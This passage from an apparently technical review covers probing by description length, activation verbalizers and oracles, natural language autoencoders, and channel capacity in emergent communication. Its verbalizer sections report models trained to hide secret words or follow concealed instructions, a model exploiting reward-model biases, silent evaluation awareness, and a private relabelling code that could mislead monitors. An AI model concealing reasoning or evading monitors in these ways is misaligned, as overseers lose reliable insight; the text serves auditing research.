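| First contextual layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the first contextual layer, predicting the real labels and predicting the random tags differed by less than 6 percentage points in accuracy but by a factor of more than five in code length. The two hidden layers of the trained variational probe kept 55 and 35 units for the real labels, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

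The most surprising result came from the word vectors, where the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, so the word vector is enough to determine it, but a real tag sometimes depends on the rest of the sentence, which limits how accurate a probe on word vectors can be. The real tags still had a shorter description length, because similar words tend to have similar tags. Accuracy and description length therefore measure different things, although Voita and Titov treat the accuracy result as an error that description length corrects.

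The gap between real and random labels partly follows from how the control task works. A probe can only guess the random tag of a new word, so any code needs, on average, at least the entropy of the tag distribution for each distinct word. Real labels need fewer bits than this whenever a probe can generalize from some words to others. The shorter code is evidence of structure in the representation, but it does not show that the contextual layers contribute anything, because ELMo's word vectors already produce one.

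### Stability across probe settings

Accuracy depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the probe. Voita and Titov tried ten versions, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real labels in eight of the ten. Both codes, however, were shorter for the real labels in all ten.

The ranking of the contextual layers was also stable. For the real labels, the online code took 87,000 to 96,000 bits on the first contextual layer and 107,000 to 116,000 on the second. Accuracy could not rank these layers reliably. The first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one random seed, but the second led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another.

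The lengths for random tags were much less stable. On the first contextual layer, they ranged from 477,000 to 790,000 bits, and smaller probes gave longer lengths. This evidence supports using description length to rank layers on a real task. It gives less support to any particular ratio between the real and random lengths, because that ratio can change by more than half with the size of the probe. All ten probes were ordinary networks with hidden layers, so the experiment did not test linear probes or other designs.

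### Untrained networks

To compare ELMo with an untrained network, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's learned word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random matrices. They used seven tasks, four of which appear below. The phrase task asks for the grammatical type of a phrase, and the coreference task asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits. Results for the trained and untrained networks come from the first contextual layer.

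| Task | Accuracy (%), trained / untrained | Length, word vectors | Length, trained | Length, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Phrase type | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 / 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 |

On part of speech, the trained and untrained networks differ by only 2 points in accuracy, but the untrained network's code is about 50% longer, so code length separates them more clearly. Compared with the word vectors, the trained layer saved 270,000 bits on part of speech and the untrained layer saved 168,000, or 62% as much. On phrase type, the untrained layer saved only 12% as much as the trained one. Training therefore mattered far more for recognizing phrases than for tagging words, which would be hard to see from the trained network's code lengths alone.

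Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree, and they mostly do. One exception is coreference on the second contextual layer, where the online code was shorter for the trained network than for the untrained one (55,000 bits against 65,000), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained network (54,300 against 56,800). Blier and Ollivier had earlier found the variational code much less efficient than the online code on images. Since the online code also works with a standard probe, it is the more practical choice. A small difference under either code needs checking with the other.

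### The amount of data changes the answer

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that description length depends on the size of the dataset. They plot a probe's expected loss on new data against the number of training labels. The usual test measures one point on this curve, at the size of the experimenter's dataset. The online code measures the area under the curve up to that size. If the curves for two representations cross, either measure can favour one on a small dataset and the other on a large one.

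They illustrate this with a task in which each input is a string of d random bits, and the label says whether a fixed, unknown subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. The two representations are a noisy copy of the label and the input itself. If the copy is wrong one time in ten, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode from it, however much data there is. If d is 50, a probe that can solve exactly for the subset from the input needs 1 bit for each of 50 independent examples and none after that. The copy therefore gives the shorter code up to about 107 labels, after which the input does.

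Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in ELMo. With 461 part-of-speech labels, the word vectors had the shortest description length, at 885 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) against 1,009 for the first contextual layer. With 474,838 labels, they had the longest, at 92,403 nats against 52,649. On handwritten digits, the representation that was best of three at 60 labels was no longer the best at 31,936.

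Their main alternative, surplus description length, starts from a target loss ε that counts as solving the task. It adds up only the loss above the target:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i labels. Once the probe reaches the target, more data adds nothing. In the invented example with 800 labels, a target of 0.25 bits gives 300 bits for A and 520 for B. Sending another 800 labels at 0.25 bits each would add 200 bits to both description lengths and leave the surplus unchanged. A simpler alternative, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of labels that brings the expected loss down to ε.

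For ELMo, with a target of 0.1 nats, the surplus was 2,765 for the first contextual layer and 7,070 for the second. The probe on the word vectors never reached the target, so Whitney and colleagues could report only that the surplus for that layer exceeded 40,883. With 461 labels, they could give only lower bounds for all three layers. Reporting only bounds when there is too little data to solve the task with any layer is an advantage over description length, which ranks the layers anyway.

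The target is also a choice that can change the ranking. In the random-bits example, a target of 0.5 bits favours the noisy copy, because the probe reaches it almost immediately. A target of 0.4 favours the input, because no probe trained on the copy can reach it. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the target. This at least makes the standard explicit, whereas dataset size often reflects only how many labels someone happened to collect.

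### The Bayesian reply

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, disagree with both approaches. They argue that a measure of how easily a reader can extract a property should describe how hard the task is with limited data, rather than the size or complexity of the probe. Their reader is a Bayesian agent, which starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset d_N of N examples. Bayesian mutual information is

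I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

The first term is the agent's average log loss when it predicts the label T without the representation R, and the second is its loss with R. Both averages use the true frequencies of the labels, so an agent can't lower its loss by being confidently wrong.

In the invented example, the loss without a representation is 2 bits. Subtracting each loss on the earlier learning curve from 2 bits shows how much the representation provides. Representation A provides 1.0 bit after 100 labels, 1.5 after 200 and 1.75 after 400. Representation B provides 0.2, 0.8 and 1.75.

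Unlike Shannon's quantity, Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but an agent expects them to match two times in three. Its average loss in predicting the first coin is 1 bit without seeing the second and about 1.08 bits after seeing it, so the information is about −0.08 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell found the same effect in English dependency labelling. With very little data, representations from BERT and similar models gave worse predictions than the label frequencies alone, while the simpler fastText vectors helped. With more data, the representations from BERT and similar models did better than fastText.

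They also show that surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues had presented as bounded, can grow without limit. Whether it does depends on the target loss. If the target is the lowest achievable loss, a probe with continuous weights may approach it without ever reaching it, so every new label adds a little more surplus. These amounts shrink, but they can still add up to infinity, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The objection doesn't apply to the version with a realistic tolerance, which sets the target slightly above the lowest achievable loss. A probe that learns the task gets below that target after finitely many labels, and the surplus stops growing.

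All of these measures depend on the probe. As data accumulates, Bayesian mutual information approaches usable information for the class of readers that the agent's prior allows. It equals Shannon's mutual information only if that class includes the true relationship. For the scrambled pair (a XOR b, b), a linear probe will need 1 bit per label however much data it gets, while a probe that can multiply the two entries soon needs almost none. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the probe's design and training procedure, and suggest combining several. Reporting the whole learning curve for more than one kind of probe lets others calculate any of these quantities.

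### Recent uses

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) applied the online code to activations from BERT, RoBERTa and JINA, a family of document retrieval models. Its probes predicted people's gender from their biographies, using a dataset of 396,347 biographies. The study repeated the test on networks with random weights.

In each model, compression fell through the earlier layers and rose to its highest value in the last one. Near the low point, usually close to the end of the network, the random network gave better compression than the trained one. Training had made gender information harder to extract from those layers, but without the random network as a baseline, someone using a probe might have concluded that training had put the information there.

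A model can encode gender without using it, so Zakizadeh and Pilehvar go too far in calling a layer biased if gender compresses much better from it than from its random counterpart. In their own results, some methods that reduced bias in a model's outputs increased the compression of gender inside it.

Other recent work applies the principle to different objects. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) used the online code to look for features of speech sounds in models of word forms. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applied it to the importance scores that explanation methods produce. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counted the bits needed to send a vision model's activations themselves, at a chosen level of error. A short code there means the activations can be described compactly, not that they predict any label.

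Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapted the measure to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. They want to know whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already had. Their measure subtracts what the labels would cost under the final model:

EDL = L_online − n × (final model's loss per label on new data).

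They prove that the expected excess is zero when labels are random and independent from one example to the next, because memorizing old labels doesn't help the model predict new ones. But in the control task for probes, each word keeps its random tag, so a memorized tag helps whenever the word appears again, and the excess can be large. Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate their epiplexity measure in a similar way, as the area under a model's loss curve above its final loss, but they use it to compare training datasets.

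No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used this kind of measure on agents' messages or on chain of thought. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) comes closest. It used an online code to estimate how many bits it takes to describe what messages refer to, given the messages. Its agents described 64 objects, each with two attributes that could take eight values, using the 64 possible two-symbol messages from a vocabulary of eight symbols. A language can carry the full 6 bits whether it uses one symbol for each attribute or assigns messages to objects at random, but a learner needs far fewer examples to learn the first kind.

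## Tools that put activations into words: whose knowledge they report

An activation verbalizer is a second language model that receives activations from the model under study, called the target, and describes them in ordinary language or answers questions about them. This makes it more flexible than a probe, which can answer only the question it was trained on. An auditor could ask a verbalizer what the target is concealing without training a separate probe for each possible secret.

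A verbalizer is a very powerful reader of activations, often a copy of the target itself, so it can answer correctly without detecting anything about how the target processed its input. It may reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. It may recognize a name and supply the rest from its own knowledge. Or it may invent an account plausible enough for a judge to accept.

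*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by using the model from outside, for example by prompting it. The paper examines whether earlier tests of verbalizers required privileged information.

### A baseline without activations

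The two methods examined were Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes needs no training. The experimenter records the target model's activation at one token (a word or part of a word), inserts it into the verbalizer while the verbalizer reads a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and lets the verbalizer continue the text. In LIT, the experimenter inserts the activations from every token, after first training the verbalizer on questions about activations that the trainers can already answer.

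Earlier studies had tested both methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the verbalizer received the original text and the question but no activations, much like the input-alone baseline for probes. The target and the verbalizer were both Llama-3.1-8B, and an output counted as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

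| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

LIT did better than the baseline on the two questions about athletes, but their averages were the same. With another model, Ministral-8B, the text-only baseline scored 0.68 and LIT scored 0.61. A good score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input.

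In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contain enough of the input for a verbalizer to work this way. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations at one layer, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 0.64. Reconstructing the text would therefore be enough to explain LIT's score, though the experiment doesn't prove that LIT does this internally.

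### When the verbalizer and the target know different things

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained target models on their biographies. They made three versions of the data. In the first, the attributes fitted what each name suggests. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, they made up both the names and the attributes.

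LIT named the right country 72% of the time on the first version, although the verbalizer had never seen these people. It was right 3% of the time on the shuffled version. When the verbalizer was given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. It apparently recovered the person's name from the activations and guessed the country from that.

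On the third version, both methods scored zero on every attribute. That result is harder to interpret, because a verbalizer may fail to produce a made-up word that wasn't in its training data, even if it decodes the activation correctly. The shuffled version avoids this problem because all its answers are familiar words.

Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which they trained the verbalizer on facts about the made-up people and gave it activations from a Llama model that had not been trained on them. LIT's accuracy averaged 0.27 across the six attributes, ranging from 0.12 to 0.45. When the target had also been trained on the facts, the average was 0.24. Guessing probably accounts for part of both figures, because each attribute had only a few possible values. Even so, training the target on the facts made no visible difference to accuracy.

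### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to build a general-purpose verbalizer by training on about a million examples. Some were questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded activation v. Early in the network, the method changes the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder to

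h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This scaling makes the inserted signal as large as the one already there.

The main tests used models with secrets. In one, called Taboo, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models followed instructions concealed in the prompt, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks.

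The Taboo test largely avoids the problems that Li and colleagues raise. The secret word was not in the text, and Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle only on activations from the original model, so it could not have learned in advance which word a particular copy was concealing. The test with concealed instructions is weaker because the prompt contained the instructions in base64, a standard encoding that an outsider could decode.

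Anthropic warned that oracles might be too expressive. Suppose the target model's activations represent several facts about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer that conclusion from those facts and report it as the target model's belief.

### Text inversion

The workshop study *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in 2026. It called answers "text inversion" when they paraphrased text recovered from near the activation. The oracles were well prepared to do this because most of their training was predicting nearby tokens. They scored at or near chance on all three of the study's tasks in which recovering the text would not help. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives a longer account.

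- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the answer to a problem before the target wrote anything. It gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8369.
- **Sycophancy.** In half of 20 responses, a hint about the user's preference had changed the target's answer, but its reasoning never mentioned the user. The oracle separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but only on the examples that had trained it.
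- **Missing information.** The target received either a complete problem or one without a necessary fact. The oracle then read activations from 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that were identical in both cases. It gave the same verdict for both versions of 53 phrases and never identified the missing fact.

The last task is the most convincing, because it kept the words fixed and changed only what had come before them.

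The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a target model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific, but this fell to about 5% when the researchers excluded answers that another model could give from the preceding text. In 15 cases, the researchers then edited the earlier reasoning so that the target model abandoned its line of reasoning for a different reason. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the activations.

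The study also found an oracle answering from its own knowledge. Qwen3 models often give false accounts of politically sensitive events in China or refuse to discuss them. The oracle appeared to reveal information missing from the target's answers, but it gave that information even more readily when it received no activations. Its training had apparently loosened the restrictions on its answers.

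The best evidence that the oracles read information in the activations came from steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. When the target model was steered weakly towards pirates, its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the steering, but a model that read only the text did not.

Later work has not removed these difficulties. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training but describe the capability gains as marginal. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that for free-text answers, agreement among 20 sampled answers was the best guide to whether an oracle was right. But an oracle that answered 10 to every sum, without reading the activations, would also give consistent answers. An oracle's failure also does not show that there is nothing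 to find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on models that were concealing a word, and each oracle rarely recovered the word concealed by the model it was trained on.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training minimizes the average squared error ‖h − R(z)‖². The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

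FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − R(z)‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always answering with the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders start from training on summaries of the input text, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and finish at 0.6 to 0.8.

A high reconstruction score shows that the text helps to identify the activation, but the text may still be false or even unreadable. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that a consistent relabelling leaves every reconstruction score unchanged. If the verbalizer swapped "true" and "false" in every explanation and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same, but a human reader would learn the opposite of what was meant.

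Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points lowered the score only slightly. But the explanations still often contained false claims about the input. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and deleting true claims generally hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details.

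Reconstruction can also come largely from the input text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read activations from 12 positions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested what readers can learn from the explanations. Monitors scored 58 to 74% at matching Qwen2.5-7B's explanations to the right conversation, on a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect. A language model reading the explanations scored 12% at telling a true account of a conversation from versions with one or two false details, compared with 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

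The evidence from audits is more favourable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Auditing agents that used an autoencoder discovered this motive without access to the training data. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model being audited, so it may have drawn on knowledge in its own weights. An autoencoder trained at a later layer did not reveal the motive, which suggests that the activations mattered too. Either source is useful to an auditor, but only the activations can show what the model was processing at that moment.

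They also used the explanations to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. The explanations mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, the model's output never mentioned it. More realistic prompts generally reduced these mentions. Both results could come from text inversion, since a verbalizer that recovers the input can recognize a test from it. Adding or subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness also moved the rate of these mentions in the expected direction. This is better evidence that the verbalizer reads the concept from activations, but it doesn't show that the concept was present before anyone added it.

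### Reasoning in a single forward pass

A verbalizer would be most valuable for reasoning that never appears in text. A model does this reasoning during a forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces one token. Bazzani and Mossing looked for it by having Qwen3-8B solve 4,913 mathematics problems without writing any working. They took the activation just before each answer and asked a judge whether any of five explanations of it described a plausible method. The score rose early in training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving.

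A verbalizer may describe a plausible method that the model didn't use. If it recovered the problem and the likely answer, it could invent steps to connect them. On competition mathematics, explanations invented from the problem and the answer can reconstruct activations about as well as real explanations from openly available autoencoders. Until real explanations do clearly better, a plausible method is weak evidence about hidden reasoning.

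*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by whether they help to predict behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed a function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. A predictor had to judge in advance whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Explanations from oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not make its predictions better than those made from the transcript alone. The explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them.

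### Control that an outsider could not imitate

Privileged information also matters for claims that a model can access its own activations. In neurofeedback experiments, people see a score based on their brain activity and learn to raise it without knowing what it measures. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this to language models in 2025 and reported that the models could control their activations. But their models saw labeled example sentences, such as kind ones marked 1 and cruel ones marked 0. A model could succeed by continuing the pattern, without special access to its activations.

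Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) removed that clue. They told the model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximize a score from 0 to 100. A probe computed the score from the model's activations, for example by measuring how positive the sentence seemed. An outsider reading the conversation could not tell what the score measured. In separate runs, the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random.

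In the sentiment experiment, the probe's readings at the middle layer became more positive under all three scoring rules, including the random one, so comparing only the first and last turns would have looked like successful control. Aoki and colleagues compared the two opposite rules with each other, across four models, three datasets, five layers and two measures. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests, but it was always small, and it varied between models and datasets.

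Some of those 45 results may not reflect control either. Opposite rules give the same activations opposite scores, so the models receive different numbers under each rule, and a run of high scores could itself make the activations more positive. The study does not rule out privileged control, as Aoki and colleagues acknowledge, but it leaves little support for the earlier claim.

### Controls for a verbalizer

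The following controls cover the main ways in which a verbalizer can mislead.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Give a strong model the transcript, with and without the verbalizer's output | Whether the text already gave the answer |
| Remove the activations, or replace them with some from another input | Whether the verbalizer needed them |
| Keep the nearby text the same but change the target's internal state | Whether the verbalizer only recovers text |
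| Teach the target facts that conflict with the verbalizer's knowledge | Whose knowledge the answer reflects |
| Have a model invent explanations from the input and output | Whether a plausible story would score as well |
| Train a probe on the same activations | Whether the information was there to find |

The first control is conditional probing with the transcript as the baseline, and its result depends on how strong the reader is. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group, native language or historical period, it usually did better from explanations of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, however, did much better from the text alone. The explanations brought out information that Qwen could not report, but a stronger outside reader could infer it from the text.

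A probe is most useful when a verbalizer fails, because it can show whether the activations contained the missing information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether explanations reveal that a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, so the verbalizer had missed it. The arithmetic test of the oracles has no comparable check, so it can't rule out that the target model had not yet computed the answer at the layer the oracle read.

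## Limiting the channel: how many bits a message can hold

The total information in an activation is rarely worth measuring. But if a message is made of symbols and an experimenter fixes its alphabet and length, the number of possible messages limits how much even the most powerful reader could learn from it.

Researchers usually study such messages in sender-receiver games, which reward both agents when the receiver acts correctly on the sender's symbols. With messages of L symbols from an alphabet of V, there are V^L possible messages, so the channel's capacity is

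log₂(V^L) = L log₂ V bits.

Capacity is an upper limit on how much information a channel can carry, so it doesn't show how much was actually sent. For example, a sender that always emits the same symbol transmits no information, however many symbols it could have used.

A task can also require far fewer bits than an observer assumes. In a game that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the receiver had to pick the right one of two photographs, drawn from about 500 categories such as dogs and cars. Naming a category takes about 9 bits, but choosing between two pictures takes only 1. When Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the experiment and then tested the agents on pictures of random noise, the agents did nearly as well as on photographs. The agents were probably using their symbols to compare some simple visual property, such as brightness, and evidently not to name categories.

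### Sixteen objects, two symbols

Suppose there are sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. The sender names each object with two symbols from the alphabet a, b, c, d. The capacity is 2 log₂ 4 = 4 bits, exactly enough to identify one of the sixteen objects. Each cell below gives an object's message in two codes.

| | Circle | Square | Star | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
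| Red | aa / db | ab / bb | ac / aa | ad / cb |
| Blue | ba / da | bb / ac | bc / ba | bd / bd |
| Green | ca / ab | cb / ca | cc / dc | cd / cc |
| Yellow | da / dd | db / cd | dc / bc | dd / ad |

In the code on the left, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Researchers call such a language compositional, because the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. The code on the right uses the same sixteen messages but assigns them to objects in a scrambled order. Both codes transmit 4 bits, and a receiver that knows the code being used wins every game.

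There are 16! one-to-one codes, about 21 trillion, so specifying one takes about 44 bits. Only 1,152 of them, about one in 18 billion, give each attribute its own position. That count comes from two choices of position for colour, times 4! ways to assign symbols to colours, times 4! ways to assign symbols to shapes. Specifying one of these codes takes about 10 bits. Agents can win the game with any of the 21 trillion codes, so winning does not show that their code is compositional. The one-in-18-billion figure is not the chance that agents will find a compositional code, because training does not pick codes uniformly at random.

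A claim of compositional language needs a comparison with randomly permuted codebooks, which keep the messages, the capacity and the achievable accuracy but remove any consistent relation between symbols and attributes. The usual measure for this comparison is topographic similarity. The experimenter computes the distance between each pair of objects and the distance between their messages, then takes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) credits the measure to Brighton and Kirby.

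In the example, let the distance between objects be the number of attributes that differ, and the distance between messages the number of positions that differ. Of the 120 pairs of objects, 48 share a colour or a shape. If n of those 48 pairs also have messages with a symbol in common at the same position, then

topographic similarity = (n/120 − 0.16) / 0.24.

The code on the left has n = 48 and a similarity of 1. Random permutations have an average n of 19.2, which corresponds to a similarity of 0. The scrambled code in the table has n = 20 and a similarity of 0.03.

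*Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) ran this comparison with eight shapes and four colours, teaching newly initialized listeners one perfect language and 100 permuted ones. The listeners learned the perfect language much faster, even though every language gave each object its own message. The permuted languages had an average topographic similarity of 0.13. Uniformly random permutations should average 0 under any measure of distance, so the permuted languages probably kept some of the original structure. It is therefore safer for a study to compute its own baseline than to assume it is zero.

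Scoring above permuted codebooks does not show that communication produced the structure. Lazaridou and colleagues found topographic similarity significantly above the permuted level in all their experiments, but messages from untrained agents also had some structure, even though those agents communicated no better than chance. A network with random weights tends to turn similar inputs into similar outputs, so an untrained sender is needed as a second baseline, just as an untrained network is in probing. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) compared the description lengths of agents' languages with two other baselines, shuffled messages and randomly generated ones.

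### Narrowing the channel

One remedy for a channel that allows too many codes is to narrow it. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, using 64 objects that varied in colour, shape and style, with four possible values for each attribute. One agent saw an object but did not know which two attributes the other agent had to report. The other agent asked two one-symbol questions and received a one-symbol answer to each. All the agents played almost perfectly on the objects used in training, so the results for objects left out of training are more informative.

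| Symbols available for answers | Capacity of two answers | Answering agent remembers the first round | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12 bits | Yes | 25.6% |
| 12 | 7.2 bits | Yes | 38.5% |
| 4 | 4 bits | No | 74.4% |

Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. With 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and named the whole object with an arbitrary pair of symbols. With twelve symbols, as many as there are attribute values in this world, two answers could still carry more than the 6 bits needed to name an object. The agents again settled on an arbitrary code, this time for pairs of attributes.

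With four symbols and no memory, each question came to stand for one attribute and each answer for one value. The rules nearly guarantee this. Two answers now carry 4 bits, exactly enough for the two attributes requested. Suppose the questioner picks its questions from the task alone, and uses question Y both when it needs colour and shape and when it needs shape and style. Because there is no spare capacity, the answer to Y can depend only on colour and shape in the first task, and only on shape and style in the second. An agent without memory gives the same answer in both tasks, so its answer can depend only on shape. Perfect play therefore implies structure in this game, but only because the experimenters had removed the alternatives.

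Narrowing the vocabulary would not have been enough by itself, because an agent with a memory could still have used any of the 16! codes for the sixteen pairs of values. Kottur and colleagues changed vocabulary and memory together, so their results do not separate the two effects. They also tested on only about 13 objects.

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, varied the channel's capacity one bit at a time. Their inputs had six attributes with ten values each, or a million combinations, so the shortest possible code takes 20 bits. A compositional code, which reserves separate bits for each attribute, needs 4 bits per attribute, or 24 in total. The shorter code requires more memory. For five colours and five shapes, for example, an arbitrary code takes 5 bits and a compositional one takes 6, but an agent has to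 memorize 25 entries to use the arbitrary code instead of 10.

They trained models with between 72,000 and 1.5 million parameters on channels of 19 to 25 bits. As expected, none succeeded with 19 bits, but none succeeded with 20 either. In one of two architectures, models above a certain size began to succeed reliably at 22 bits. A code that succeeds at 22 or 23 bits cannot keep the attributes separate, because separate codes do not fit. Limiting capacity therefore makes it easier to refute a claim of compositionality than to support one.

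At 24 bits, the best runs had perfectly separated codes at every model size except the smallest. Resnick and colleagues had also predicted that very large models would memorize the training examples instead. One run with 971,400 parameters did, scoring 100% in training and 0% on new combinations, but this was an exception. They never found the upper size limit they had expected.

*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) also shows the need for spare capacity. Its receiver had to reconstruct objects with two to four attributes. In games with at least 625 objects, the smallest channel on which agents learned to communicate had, on average, 5.9 times as many messages as there were objects, or about 2.6 extra bits. Setting the limit at the theoretical minimum may therefore prevent any communication, while a looser limit admits many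 kinds of code.

### Agents send little more than the task requires

Spare capacity does not mean that agents fill it. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, measured how much information passed through a channel that was much larger than necessary. The sender saw an 8-bit number and sent one of 1,024 symbols, a capacity of 10 bits. The receiver already had k of the number's bits and had to output all eight. For trained agents, which always respond to an input in the same way,

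H(sender's input) ≥ H(message) ≥ H(correct answer | receiver's input).

The first inequality holds because the message is computed from the input. The second holds because the receiver has only the message and its own input. In this game, the message entropy must lie between 8 − k and 8 bits.

The amount of information sent stayed close to the minimum. As the experimenters hid more bits from the receiver, the sender transmitted more, although it saw the same numbers throughout. Results were similar when agents sorted images of two handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 classes. The exception was when the receiver already had the whole number. Messages then carried considerable information, but the receiver ignored it. All these figures cover only successful runs, and with one common training method, about 80% of runs on the number game failed.

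Kharitonov and colleagues also trained agents to classify images with randomly shuffled labels, a task that resembles the control tasks used for probes. Without a discrete channel between them, the two agents memorized the labels almost perfectly within 150 passes through the data. With a channel that closely approximated discrete symbols, accuracy was still well below 20% after 200 passes. To memorize the labels, the agents would have had to coordinate many arbitrary facts through their messages.

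Message entropy is therefore a better guide than capacity to how rich a language is. A large vocabulary is no evidence that agents discuss many things, and agents have little reason to develop a complex code to win a simple game.

### Generalizing without a tidy code

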